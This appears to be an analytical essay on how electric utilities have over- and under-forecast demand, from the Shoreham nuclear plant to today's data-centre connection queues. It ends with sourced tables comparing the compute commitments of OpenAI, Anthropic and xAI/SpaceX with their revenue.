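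About $2 billion of that was the cost of borrowed money, which grew with every delay. In the EPRI model, delaying a plant was an important protection against overbuilding. Delay works well while the plant is only a design or a licence, but once a company has borrowed billions to build it, delaying the plant can cost more than finishing it.

In December 1985 the state's utility commission blamed management for $1.4 billion of the cost, which fell on shareholders. Customers had to cover the other $4.2 billion over 40 years. Even so, the company was close to failing. At the end of 1988 it needed $575 million for the following year and expected only $235 million in cash from its business, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *LILCO*. By then the state had agreed to rescue it. Under the deal reported in May 1988 in the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*, the company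 would give up the plant for one dollar and get a guaranteed 5 percent price rise in each of the next three years.

By 1995 Shoreham made up about 27 percent of the average customer's bill. CNNfn's *Lilco agreement reached* (1997) describes a deal in which a state authority agreed to take over the company's power lines and most of the costs it was still recovering from customers, including Shoreham's. The authority paid less tax and borrowed more cheaply, so rates fell by 20 percent, but the public now owed the debt. Long Island Press (2011) reported lasting resentment that the takeover had let shareholders and bondholders escape responsibility.

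Shoreham is weak evidence about demand forecasts, because the plant would probably have run if the county had cooperated. It is better evidence about who pays for a surplus, since shareholders paid only a quarter of the bill for a plant that produced nothing.

### Fear of shortage or a missed change in trend

Utilities had good reason to build more than they expected to need, so some of the surplus was intentional. But national figures suggest that mistaken growth forecasts added more. Peak demand was 344 gigawatts in 1973 and 415 gigawatts in 1982. A planner in 1973 who expected 7.1 percent annual growth and wanted a 20 percent reserve would have aimed for about 765 gigawatts by 1982. The same reserve above the actual 1982 peak would have required 498 gigawatts, so the forecast error would have added 267 gigawatts to the plan. Raising the reserve to 40 percent, about the highest figure in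 EPRI's illustrations, would have added only 83.

Utilities had 578 gigawatts available in 1982, almost exactly 40 percent above the peak. They had started on far more capacity but cancelled much of it, leaving abandoned sites that no reserve margin includes. The 40 percent margin alone could therefore give the impression that they had followed EPRI's most cautious advice.

Cost asymmetry alone also does not explain the fan of NERC forecasts. A forecaster who aims high because shortages are expensive should aim high by a similar amount every year, if the forecasts all look ten years ahead and the uncertainty stays about the same. But NERC's forecast growth rate more than halved in seven years. Its forecasts after 1983 then turned out too low, according to *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* in Public Utilities Fortnightly, even though shortages were still expensive.

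In 1983 the forecast was 0.7 percentage points above the growth since 1973. If planners had deliberately added that much in 1977, it would explain less than a quarter of that year's 3.1-point gap. This is a rough estimate, because planners were probably less certain in 1977 and may have added more. The timing of reactor orders also suggests that deliberate additions were not the main cause of the gap. Before EPRI published its model, utilities had already ordered most of the reactors they would later cancel. They cancelled or indefinitely postponed every reactor they ordered after 1975.

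Unequal costs may have mattered more by delaying the correction. A planner who expects to be blamed for blackouts, and expects customers to pay for spare plants, has reason to wait for several years of slow growth before cancelling anything. Bonneville was still warning of shortages while its region's forecasts fell each year. Nobody has measured how much of the delay came from this incentive and how much from a belief that the earlier growth in demand would return, and the people involved may not have known.

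## What electric utilities have forecast since 1984

After forecasting far too much demand in the 1970s, NERC began to forecast too little. Public Utilities Fortnightly compared the forecasts NERC had made since 1983 with the growth that followed, using data available by March 2004. NERC had underestimated growth in peak demand every time, and all its five-year projections were also too low.

### From too low to too high

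In November 2000, NERC conceded that it had underestimated demand and promised to revise its methods, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand* (2000). Its new ten-year forecast still showed growth slowing in all three of the country's big grids.

| Grid | NERC's forecast of yearly growth, from 2000 | Growth over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
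| Eastern | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Western | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Texas | 2.8% | 3.2% |

NERC thought extreme weather and a strong economy had pushed demand up. This time growth did slow, by much more than NERC expected. US electricity use grew 2.4 percent a year in the 1990s, 0.8 percent in the 2000s and 0.2 percent in the 2010s, according to slides from the consultancy Grid Strategies at a conference of state energy officials (NASEO (2026)). In 2000, NERC forecast overall growth of 1.9 percent a year. A utility that trusted this forecast would have expected about 11 percent more demand in 2010 than it got.

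Merchant power companies, which sell electricity on the open market with no regulator to guarantee their income, did worse. Some expected demand to grow 3 percent a year or more. By late 2000, companies had announced over 190 gigawatts of new plants for 2004, but NERC expected demand to rise by only 60.5 gigawatts. Three of the big merchant companies, NRG, Mirant and Calpine, went bankrupt between 2003 and 2005.

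Regulated utilities have also overestimated growth in demand. In *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning*, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared the long-range plans that twelve utilities in the western United States filed in the early 2000s with the utilities' later plans, up to 2014. A related 2018 article, *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning*, found that most of the twelve had overestimated the growth of both energy use and peak demand. The later plans generally took new information into account but still forecast too much growth. More complicated forecasting methods were only mildly associated with accuracy.

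The Berkeley researchers also found no direct relationship between the utilities' purchases of new capacity and the growth of their customers' demand. The utilities had tested how their plans would cope with faster or slower growth, but those tests seem not to have affected later purchases, even when the forecasts were badly wrong. The researchers concluded that forecast accuracy may matter less for purchasing than people generally believe.

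RMI's *The Billion-Dollar Costs of Forecasting Electricity Demand*, from about 2017, found that for at least a decade planners nationwide had overestimated demand by about one percentage point for each year they looked ahead. A ten-year forecast was therefore more than 10 percent too high on average, about the same error as in NERC's forecast from 2000. The finding supports RMI's campaign for small, quick projects in place of large power plants, but the Berkeley researchers, who had no such stake, also found that forecasts were too high.

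### Why the errors changed direction

RMI gave three reasons for the high forecasts. The American economy needed 40 percent less energy per dollar of output than in 1990. A blackout was worse for planners than a spare plant. And utilities could profit from plants that hardly ever ran. The Berkeley researchers attributed much of the error to planners assuming too much economic growth.

The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson worked out the profit motive in 1962. Suppose regulators let a utility earn a return of up to *s* on its capital, and investors need only *r* to supply the money. If *r* is 6 percent and *s* is 9 percent, every $1 billion the utility puts into plants earns its shareholders $30 million a year more than they require. In the model, the utility chooses capital K and labour L to get the largest possible profit,

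R(K, L) − wL − rK,

where R is revenue and w is the wage. The regulator's condition is that revenue after wages, R − wL, can be no more than sK. At the utility's best choice, the last unit of capital brings in

r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how tightly the cap binds. An unregulated company would stop buying capital when the last unit brought in just *r*. The regulated one keeps going, because more capital raises the profit it may keep. With λ at 0.5 in this example, it builds as though capital cost 3 percent.

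Averch and Johnson wrote about how a utility chooses its equipment and didn't discuss forecasts. Their work bears on forecasts because a utility has to convince its regulator that it needs a plant, and the usual evidence is a forecast of rising demand.

Neither motive easily explains the low forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s, because blackouts were still expensive and regulators still allowed a return on capital. But both motives can weaken. Utilities entered the 1980s with so much spare capacity that they could underestimate demand for years before anyone lost power. The profit motive also reverses if *s* falls below *r*. By 1981, utility shares were selling well below book value, a sign that investors expected a lower return than they required. Regulators then made shareholders pay for part of plants like Shoreham. Executives who had watched that happen had good reason to avoid building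 new plants, and a low forecast would help justify that choice.

This explanation doesn't fit the 1990s well. By then, utility shares generally sold for more than book value again, so building was profitable, and much of the old surplus was gone, but NERC's forecasts were still too low.

A simpler explanation is that forecasters change their minds slowly. NERC forecast growth of 2.5 percent a year in 1984 and 1.9 percent in 2000. Actual electricity use grew 3.0 percent a year in the 1980s, 2.4 percent in the 1990s and only 0.8 percent in the 2000s. Actual growth fell faster than the forecasts did, so the forecasts went from too low to too high even if the forecasters' motives never changed. The economic assumptions that the Berkeley researchers blamed also fit this explanation, because a planner who always assumes an ordinary economy will forecast too little growth in a boom and too much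 after a crash. The twelve utilities they studied all made their plans in the mid-2000s and then ran into the 2008 recession, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

The same pattern continued into this decade. NERC's ten-year forecast of demand growth had fallen to about 0.6 percent a year when demand began to pick up, according to *Electricity Demand Growth and Forecasting in a Time of Change*, a report by the consultancy Brattle (Tsuchida, Lam and colleagues, 2024). NERC raised the forecast to 1.1 percent in 2023.

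Unequal costs may explain some of the over-forecasting in the 2000s and 2010s, but they can't be the main cause of a record that includes 20 years of forecasts that were too low. If utilities mostly feared shortages, they should have corrected low forecasts faster than high ones. But they took about ten years to give up the high forecasts of the 1970s, and NERC was still apologising for low ones after 17 years.

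### Data centres enter the forecasts

The forecasts have risen faster since 2023 than they ever fell. Each year Grid Strategies adds up the five-year forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with the federal energy regulator.

| Edition | Forecast growth in US peak demand |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 38 gigawatts by 2028 |
| 2024 | 128 gigawatts by 2029 |
| 2025 | 166 gigawatts by 2030 |

John Wilson of Grid Strategies thought the first of these figures was "huge" at the time, according to Latitude Media's *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years*. The second, from RTO Insider's *Grid Strategies' 5-year Demand Growth Forecast Rises*, amounts to 15.8 percent growth in five years. The third is about six times what utilities had forecast in 2022 and 15 times New York City's peak demand (Grid Strategies' *Load Growth Forecast Reports*). Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth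 Report 2025* attributes about 90 of the 166 gigawatts to data centres, and more than 80 percent of the total to six regions.

Grid Strategies itself suspects that the data-centre figure is too high. It compared the 90 gigawatts with two outside benchmarks. One is the amount of data-centre load that companies have scheduled, and the other is a projection from shipments of chips. Both come to between 60 and 65 gigawatts, which would make the utilities' figure about 40 to 50 percent too high. The chip benchmark is especially useful because a company can ask five utilities for power for the same building, but it needs only one set of chips to fill it. (Buyers can inflate chip orders too, though they have to pay for what they receive.)

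Grid Strategies' slides show electricity use growing by 5.7 percent a year from 2025 to 2030. The short-range forecast from the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics office, is only 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.6 percent in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). If both are right, use would have to grow by about 8.3 percent a year from 2028 to 2030, which is faster than the 7.4 percent of the 1960s, when American homes were getting air conditioning. That is possible, because many data centres are due late in the decade, but nearly all of the forecast growth would then come from 2028 to 2030, and the forecast for those years can't be checked yet.

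### One building, several requests

A company that wants to build one 200-megawatt data centre usually can't tell which utility will be able to connect it first, so it asks four, and their queues then hold 800 megawatts of requests for 200 megawatts of demand. Land speculators also ask, because a site with a place in the queue sells for more. As long as asking is nearly free, these requests overstate demand, just as buyers' orders do when a supplier is rationing. The forecasts behind Washington's reactors could count one factory several times in the same way.

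A single utility can also count the same data centre twice. Planners usually estimate ordinary growth from economic indicators and then add large new customers by name. If the economic forecast already includes the data-centre boom, the named data centres are counted twice. In *Long-Term Load and DER Forecasting*, a task-force report by the Energy Systems Integration Group, Giraldez, Mandelman and colleagues (2025) call avoiding this a key challenge.

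Still, utilities have an honest reason to include customers who haven't signed anything. Where power lines are full, customers can't sign for more power until new lines are approved, and planners won't approve new lines for demand that isn't in the forecast. American Electric Power, which owns utilities in several states, described this "circular reference" to PJM, the operator of the grid from New Jersey to Illinois. So AEP made its own estimate for Ohio. It started with about 35 gigawatts of requests, kept only the customers who controlled their land and were ready to sign, and counted 60 percent of their requests, the minimum they would have to pay for.

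### AEP Ohio puts a price on a request

AEP's Ohio utility stopped accepting new data centres in 2023 because it couldn't cope with the requests. By the summer of 2025 it had 50 customers asking for 30 gigawatts, about three times New York City's peak demand, according to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026). In July 2025 the state regulator ordered the utility to write special terms for data centres (PUCO, 2025). The order adopted a settlement the utility had reached with the regulator's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others.

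The new terms cover data centres that need more than 25 megawatts. The customer first pays a non-refundable fee for a connection study. If it goes ahead, it signs a twelve-year contract that includes a build-up period of up to four years. Each month it pays for up to 85 percent of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less, compared with 65 percent before, according to the law firm Vorys. A customer that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 20 could therefore pay for 85. According to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*, leaving early costs three years of minimum payments, and customers without very strong credit must post collateral worth half their minimum charges. A company that signed at four such sites in order to build at one would owe three years of minimum payments on each of the other three.

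| Stage | Data-centre load |
|---|---|
| Requests before the new terms | more than 30 gigawatts |
| Customers who paid for a study, by September 2025 | 13.0 gigawatts, at 36 sites |
| AEP's forecast to PJM, September 2025 | 11.1 gigawatts |
| Contracts signed under the new terms, by February 2026 | 5.6 gigawatts |

Applicants dropped more than half of their requests when charged a study fee, and more than half of the rest when asked to sign a contract, which left less than a fifth of the original queue.

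The third row matters most for forecasting. AEP (2025) forecast 11.1 gigawatts by counting 85 percent of the load from customers who had paid the fee. Five months later, 85 percent of the load in signed contracts came to only 4.8 gigawatts, so the forecast was more than twice what customers would commit to, even after they had paid the fee. Days before the utility announced the final figure, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association complained that the forecast was still at least 3.3 gigawatts too high and accused the utility of inflating demand to drive up the payments that power plants receive (Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*). Measured against signed contracts, the forecast was 6.3 gigawatts too high.

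AEP Ohio said the terms had filtered out speculative projects, as intended. Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reported that critics weren't persuaded. Some of the missing 24 gigawatts may instead have been real projects whose developers found the terms too expensive and went to another state or decided to build their own power plants. Across all its states, AEP's contracted new load grew by 28 gigawatts in the four months to February 2026, and only about 3 gigawatts of that was in Ohio (Megaproject's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast*). A national forecast has to separate projects that moved from speculative requests that disappeared, because the ones that moved will turn up in another utility's queue.

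AEP Ohio still has contracts for nearly 18 gigawatts, including 12.2 gigawatts signed before the new terms took effect. In July 2025, the data centres in AEP's whole part of the PJM grid, which extends well beyond Ohio, drew 1.7 gigawatts.

### Texas and PJM cut their forecasts

In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2026), forecast that peak demand would reach 368 gigawatts by 2032. The record at the time was 85.5 gigawatts. Under new state rules, ERCOT had added up what utilities told it about customers hoping to connect. Within days it told regulators that the resulting forecast was probably too high (Texas Public Radio (2026)). Peak demand set a new record of about 91 gigawatts that summer, according to DiGangi (2026) in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*. Demand would have to grow 26 percent a year from that level to reach 368 gigawatts by 2032.

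The Texas queue held about 446 gigawatts of connection requests in the spring. By ERCOT's count, nobody had submitted a study for 321 gigawatts of those requests, and 5.9 gigawatts were running. ERCOT then gave its regulators two ways to lower the forecast. They could scale the requests by the share of past projects that had connected, or count only the projects that pass a new joint review of every request of 75 megawatts or more. The regulators chose the second in June (ERCOT (2026)).

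The review has been less severe than some people expected. By late July, about 205 gigawatts were eligible for it (ERCOT (2026)), more than twice the state's record demand, though ERCOT can still decide that the grid can serve only part of that. In June, the energy data company Enverus had estimated from its own list of 197 projects that 21.7 gigawatts would be eligible (Haubert (2026), in *ERCOT Large Load*). The revised forecast was due in August, but ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) recommended delaying it until projects' classifications are final.

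PJM has been through a milder version of this. Its executives had warned that the utilities' forecasts were irrationally high (Energy Connects, *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*). PJM now asks for some minimum commitment from a data centre before counting it in the next three years of the forecast, which it uses to buy generating capacity (R Street, *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*). The January 2026 forecast was lower than the previous year's in the near term and higher in the long term (Mooney 2026, *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*).

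| Summer | Change from the 2025 forecast |
|---|---|
| 2027 | −3.7 gigawatts |
| 2029 | −4.6 gigawatts |
| 2031 | −1.6 gigawatts |
| 2040 | +18.6 gigawatts |

PJM (2026) attributes the near-term cuts to weaker forecasts for electric vehicles and the economy as well as to changes in how it counts large customers, so the new test is only part of the reason. The test also covers only the next three years, while the forecast is lower than the previous year's through 2032. PJM expects peak demand to reach about 222 gigawatts by 2036, 65.7 gigawatts more than now (Utility Dive).

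### The worry that forecasts are too low

Although the requests look inflated so far, the forecasts of data-centre demand that anyone can check have mostly been too low. PJM (2026) reports that it forecast about 7.7 gigawatts of data-centre load for July 2025 and that utilities recorded about 8.2. In Dominion's territory, which includes the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, the load was 12 percent above the forecast. PJM made the forecast only about half a year ahead, so its error is weak evidence about forecasts for 2030, but a utility that was padding its numbers wouldn't normally forecast too little.

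Longer forecasts have been further off. In May 2024 Tsuchida and colleagues estimated American data centre demand at 19 gigawatts and expected it to grow by about 16 gigawatts by 2030. They warned that estimates like theirs kept rising. A year and a half later, even the conservative benchmarks that Grid Strategies used put that growth about four times as high. EPRI, the utilities' research institute, has also raised its forecast. It now expects data centres to use between 9 and 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent today, a range 60 percent higher than in its earlier scenarios (EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026)).

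Tsuchida and colleagues, whose client was a clean-grid project, argued that forecasting too little may now cost much more than forecasting too much. They reasoned mainly from climate policy, which depends on moving cars and heating to electricity. The argument is stronger for data centres, because a developer can now build one faster than planners can study and approve the lines to serve it. S&P Global (2026) projects that PJM will be 15 gigawatts short of capacity by 2030. But a high forecast in PJM costs customers money before anyone builds anything, because the grid operator buys capacity to match the forecast and utilities pass the cost on. In 2017, RMI could treat a surplus as a modest loss spread over many customers, but that is harder to argue when the surplus could be tens of gigawatts.

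Actual demand may not settle the argument either. The consultancy Ascend Analytics expects that more than 80 percent of the large new loads trying to connect in Texas will have no matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). A data centre that can't get power never appears in the demand figures, just as a sold-out newsvendor never learns how many more customers would have come. If Texas peaks at 120 gigawatts in 2032, part of the gap to 368 will be requests that were never serious and part will be customers that the grid couldn't serve, and metered demand won't show how much of the gap is due to each.

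## What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have said and signed

Most AI developers' forecasts are less than two years old and concern 2027 or later, so nobody can yet check them against results, as one can with a 1977 electricity forecast. Many also reached the public through leaks. Each figure in the tables below therefore has a label showing its source. "Announced" means that a company told the public. "Reported" means that journalists got the figure from documents or from people who usually wouldn't give their names. "Filed" means that a company put it in a document for the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

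OpenAI is still private and has filed nothing of its own. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, published its prospectus that May, and Anthropic published one in October.

### OpenAI

| Date | Figure and what it covers | Label | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion over four years, from the backers of Stargate | Announced | Plans for nearly 7 gigawatts by September 2025 |
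| September 2025 | $300 billion of compute from Oracle over about five years | Reported | Due to start in 2027 |
| September 2025 | 10 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, and up to $100 billion from Nvidia | Announced | Nvidia invested $30 billion instead |
| October 2025 | About 30 gigawatts and $1.4 trillion, for all commitments | Announced | Still aiming for 30 gigawatts by 2030 in April 2026 |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion of compute spending by 2030 | Reported | Later forecasts were higher |
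| September 2026 | About $750 billion of compute spending through 2030 | Reported | Revenue stopped growing that autumn |

At the White House on 21 January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to raise and invest $500 billion in American data centres, $100 billion of it immediately. OpenAI did not promise to pay the $500 billion itself. Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, replied that the backers didn't have the money.

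OpenAI signed most of its large contracts that autumn. The Wall Street Journal reported the Oracle deal in September. OpenAI then announced purchases of $250 billion from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, and it had already agreed to pay the cloud firm CoreWeave up to $22.4 billion. By early November the four deals came to about $610 billion, less than half of the $1.4 trillion total that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was citing.

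The rest was probably the cost of chips and buildings that OpenAI expected its partners to finance. Altman's figures come to about $47 billion per gigawatt. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre at more than $50 billion, so $1.4 trillion is roughly the cost of building all 30 gigawatts. A developer that rents them would repay that cost over many years.

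Some of the total wasn't binding. Nvidia's part was a letter of intent, and Nvidia warned shareholders in November 2025 that the letter might never become a contract. In February 2026 Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead. A month later Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to enlarge Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas.

The existing Abilene site also seems to be late. Crusoe, which is building it for Oracle to lease to OpenAI, had planned to power all eight buildings by mid-2026. *Concentration Risk* (Zitron, 2026) reports that at most four were working in September. Zitron is one of the AI industry's harshest critics and relies on unnamed sources, so the count needs better confirmation.

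OpenAI's capacity target has changed much less than its dollar figures. OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it planned to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030, the same number Altman gave in October 2025. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, said in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, up from 0.6 the year before. Reaching 30 gigawatts by 2030 would require growth of about 74 percent a year, well below its recent pace but from a much larger base.

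Forecasts of OpenAI's compute spending through 2030 then rose. Parekh gives $665 billion for earlier in 2026 and about $750 billion by September, an increase of about 13 percent. Measured from the $600 billion that CNBC reported in February, the increase would be about 25 percent, but that figure may not cover the same costs.

#### Revenue against OpenAI's own targets

CNBC reported that OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, above the company's projection of $10 billion. In November 2025 Altman expected annualised revenue (the current rate of sales extended over twelve months) to end the year above $20 billion, and Friar later said that it had.

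OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $40 billion by July 2026 and about $50 billion at the end of September. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20 percent below what the company had expected, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That implies OpenAI had expected about $62 billion. People who spoke to reporters partly blamed the shortfall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI said that revenue from business customers had doubled, on an annualised basis, in the third quarter.

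Forlini took the revenue figures from the Wall Street Journal, which cited anonymous sources. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 relays the same report in *AI丨OpenAI第四季年化收入據報未達標* (2026), so it doesn't confirm the shortfall independently. The article adds that Friar said publicly in November that third-quarter revenue was running at close to $50 billion a year. That supports the starting point, but no outsider has published the target. Companies often set internal targets they expect to miss, so a 20 percent shortfall could reflect either a serious forecasting error or an ambitious sales plan.

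Forlini also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, a larger shortfall than it had forecast. Another, by the Financial Times, says OpenAI is struggling to raise $20 billion after reducing both the amount and the valuation it wanted. Fortune's own source said OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover almost three years of losses at this year's rate. But $750 billion over the five years to 2030 averages $150 billion a year, three times OpenAI's current revenue.

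### Anthropic

| Date | Figure and what it covers | Label | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $30 billion of Microsoft cloud services | Announced | Contract minimum of $44.9 billion, filed November 2026 |
| December 2025 | Revenue of $20 billion to $50 billion in 2026 | Announced | $33.2 billion in the first nine months |
| December 2025 | $180 billion on rented servers through 2029 | Reported | $451.6 billion signed for the period to the end of 2030 |
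| April 2026 | More than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years | Announced | Contract minimum of $110.0 billion |
| May 2026 | $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX | Filed by SpaceX | About $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity |

In a December 2025 interview, published as DealBook Summit's *Anthropic Chief Executive Has A.I. Bubble 'Concerns'*, Dario Amodei called the problem a "cone of uncertainty." TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem*, a third-party summary, quotes him extrapolating Anthropic's growth from $10 billion to $100 billion in a year and adding, "I don't believe that." He already had to decide how much compute Anthropic would need in early 2027.

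He was cautious only compared with the trend. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced the Microsoft deal and a $50 billion plan to build data centres in Texas and New York with the cloud firm Fluidstack. According to Parekh, it also told investors that it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029. Its revenue was then running at about $9 billion a year, so it planned to spend an average of five times that on servers each year.

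A month after Amodei warned Patel about bankruptcy, Anthropic signed its current contract with Google, and it signed the one with Amazon in April. Amodei hadn't necessarily changed his mind, because what he had ruled out was paying $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027, and then an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. This is close to Patel's guess that Anthropic would spend $100 billion a year by 2027 or 2028.

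#### The shortage of early 2026

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by May, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Anthropic didn't have enough machines to meet that demand, so it limited how much customers could use in each five-hour period and imposed further caps at busy times. Its main services were available about 99.1 percent of the time, equivalent to almost 80 hours of outages a year.

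Amodei denied in June that Anthropic had bought too little compute "by any reasonable standard". In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, he defended the plan for tenfold growth, arguing that a company that prepared for the first quarter's 80-fold rate but grew only tenfold would have had eight times as much compute as it needed.

This is a good defence of the forecast, but the order also depends on how much a shortage hurts the developer. Customers who hit usage limits may have tried a rival. Amodei also made the shortage sound easy to fix, saying that a developer with enough demand could always get compute and that "it might just take a month or two".

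The SpaceX deal showed that he was right about the time, but compute bought this way was expensive. Short-term compute made up $5.0 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter.

SpaceX probably sold most of it. A single client, which SpaceX calls Customer B, accounted for $5.03 billion of its third-quarter revenue, or about 34.5 percent. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic. The two amounts are almost identical and cover the same three months, but neither company has said they are the same money.

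Short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations both contributed to Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million that quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion, so the compute shortage was expensive but didn't by itself wipe out the profit.

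Anthropic also used its suppliers' money to grow. As part of the April deal, Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion, of which $20 billion depends on milestones, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Amazon has also offered a line of credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute (Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei called raising money "the buffer against this cone of uncertainty". He expected revenue to keep up with the bills, but wanted cash in case it didn't.

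#### Seven totals for the same contracts

Between September and November 2026, newspapers, newsletters and Anthropic itself published very different totals for its commitments.

| Total | Date | Label | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $517 billion | 6 September | Reported | The Information's sum of deals since October 2025 |
| At least $518 billion | 30 September | Reported | Infrastructure spending over ten years, in papers Reuters saw |
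| At least $475 billion | 26 October | Filed, via Kahn | Purchases of cloud compute |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | Filed, via Kahn | The same, plus leases of chips |
| Roughly $800 billion | 28 October | Mowshowitz's estimate | All compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Filed | All purchase and lease obligations, including some signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | Filed | The same, a week later |

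The first two figures agree almost by accident, so neither confirms the other. The Information added up public announcements, which Parekh breaks down as more than $300 billion with Amazon and Google, $80 billion with the cloud firms Lambda and Nscale, $50 billion with Fluidstack, up to $45 billion with SpaceX and $30 billion with Microsoft. Reuters had seen Anthropic's own documents, which already put the SpaceX deal at up to $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

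The October prospectus gave firmer numbers, but "at least $475 billion" is misleading because the total includes a maximum. Kahn reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX account for $389.9 billion of it. That is exactly the sum of the minimums for Amazon ($110.0 billion), Google ($114.5 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) and the maximum for SpaceX ($120.5 billion). If either side leaves the SpaceX contract as soon as it allows, Anthropic will never spend roughly three quarters of that maximum.

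The $475 billion leaves out most leases. Adding chip leases gives Kahn's $750 billion. Mowshowitz probably got $800 billion by adding the cloud purchases to the $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't begun by the end of June, which makes $796 billion. The November totals include contracts that Anthropic signed later and a larger Google minimum, which rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first and second filings.

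Anthropic expects to spend more than $900.9 billion, because that figure excludes the estimated Google TPU compute for 2028 to 2031, which would take the total past $1 trillion. The figure is also a poor measure of financial risk, because the payments run until 2045.

The most dependable part is the $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes under its take-or-pay contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, according to Sean. It can cancel the Amazon and Microsoft contracts only if the supplier breaks them, though it can drop any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Sean spreads the three minimums evenly over their terms and gets about $34 billion a year, which is half of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter.

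#### Commitments against revenue

Anthropic has $70.7 billion in compute bills due in the year to September 2027, and its third-quarter revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. Its current sales would nearly cover those bills but leave nothing for salaries or other expenses. This is a fairer comparison than setting the full $475 billion against one year's revenue, which sounds alarming mainly because the bills are spread over many years. Paying the full amount would take about seven years of sales at the third-quarter pace, or more than 14 at the first-half pace, when revenue was $16.28 billion for the six months.

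Anthropic's customers have committed far less money to it than it has committed to compute. Its $10.8 billion of contracted revenue would cover about 15 percent of the next year's compute bill. The $10.8 billion combines money customers have paid in advance with contracts they can't cancel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026).

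Many customers can leave at short notice, but so far they have spent more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent in September, which means customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. That is strong evidence of demand in a boom, but it doesn't show what they would do in a slump or after a rival released a better model. Anthropic warned investors that it expects its growth rate to decline.

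The reported compute costs also differ. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research compute and infrastructure in the first half, but EconoTimes gives $8.945 billion for all compute and infrastructure. The smaller figure fits better with Anthropic's statement that it earns more than two dollars for each dollar of compute. Kahn's figure may include other research costs.

### xAI and SpaceX

xAI ordered early and in large quantities. It built its first data centre, Colossus, in Memphis in 2024 and then doubled it, before its Grok models had anything like the paying customers of ChatGPT or Claude. In July 2025 Musk said that xAI aimed to have computing power equal to 50 million Nvidia H100 chips within five years. Part of this capacity turned out to be more useful to Anthropic than to Grok, because SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other sites.

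The contract between SpaceX and Anthropic has changed several times, and both companies have described it in filings.

| Date | Source of the terms | Price | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | Announced by Anthropic | Not given | Not given |
| 20 May 2026 | Filed by SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029 | 90 days after notice, at any time |
| 12 June 2026 | Filed by SpaceX | The same, for about 325,000 chips | Early November 2026 |
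| 26 October 2026 | Filed by Anthropic | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, up to $120.5 billion in all | Early April and end of May 2027 |

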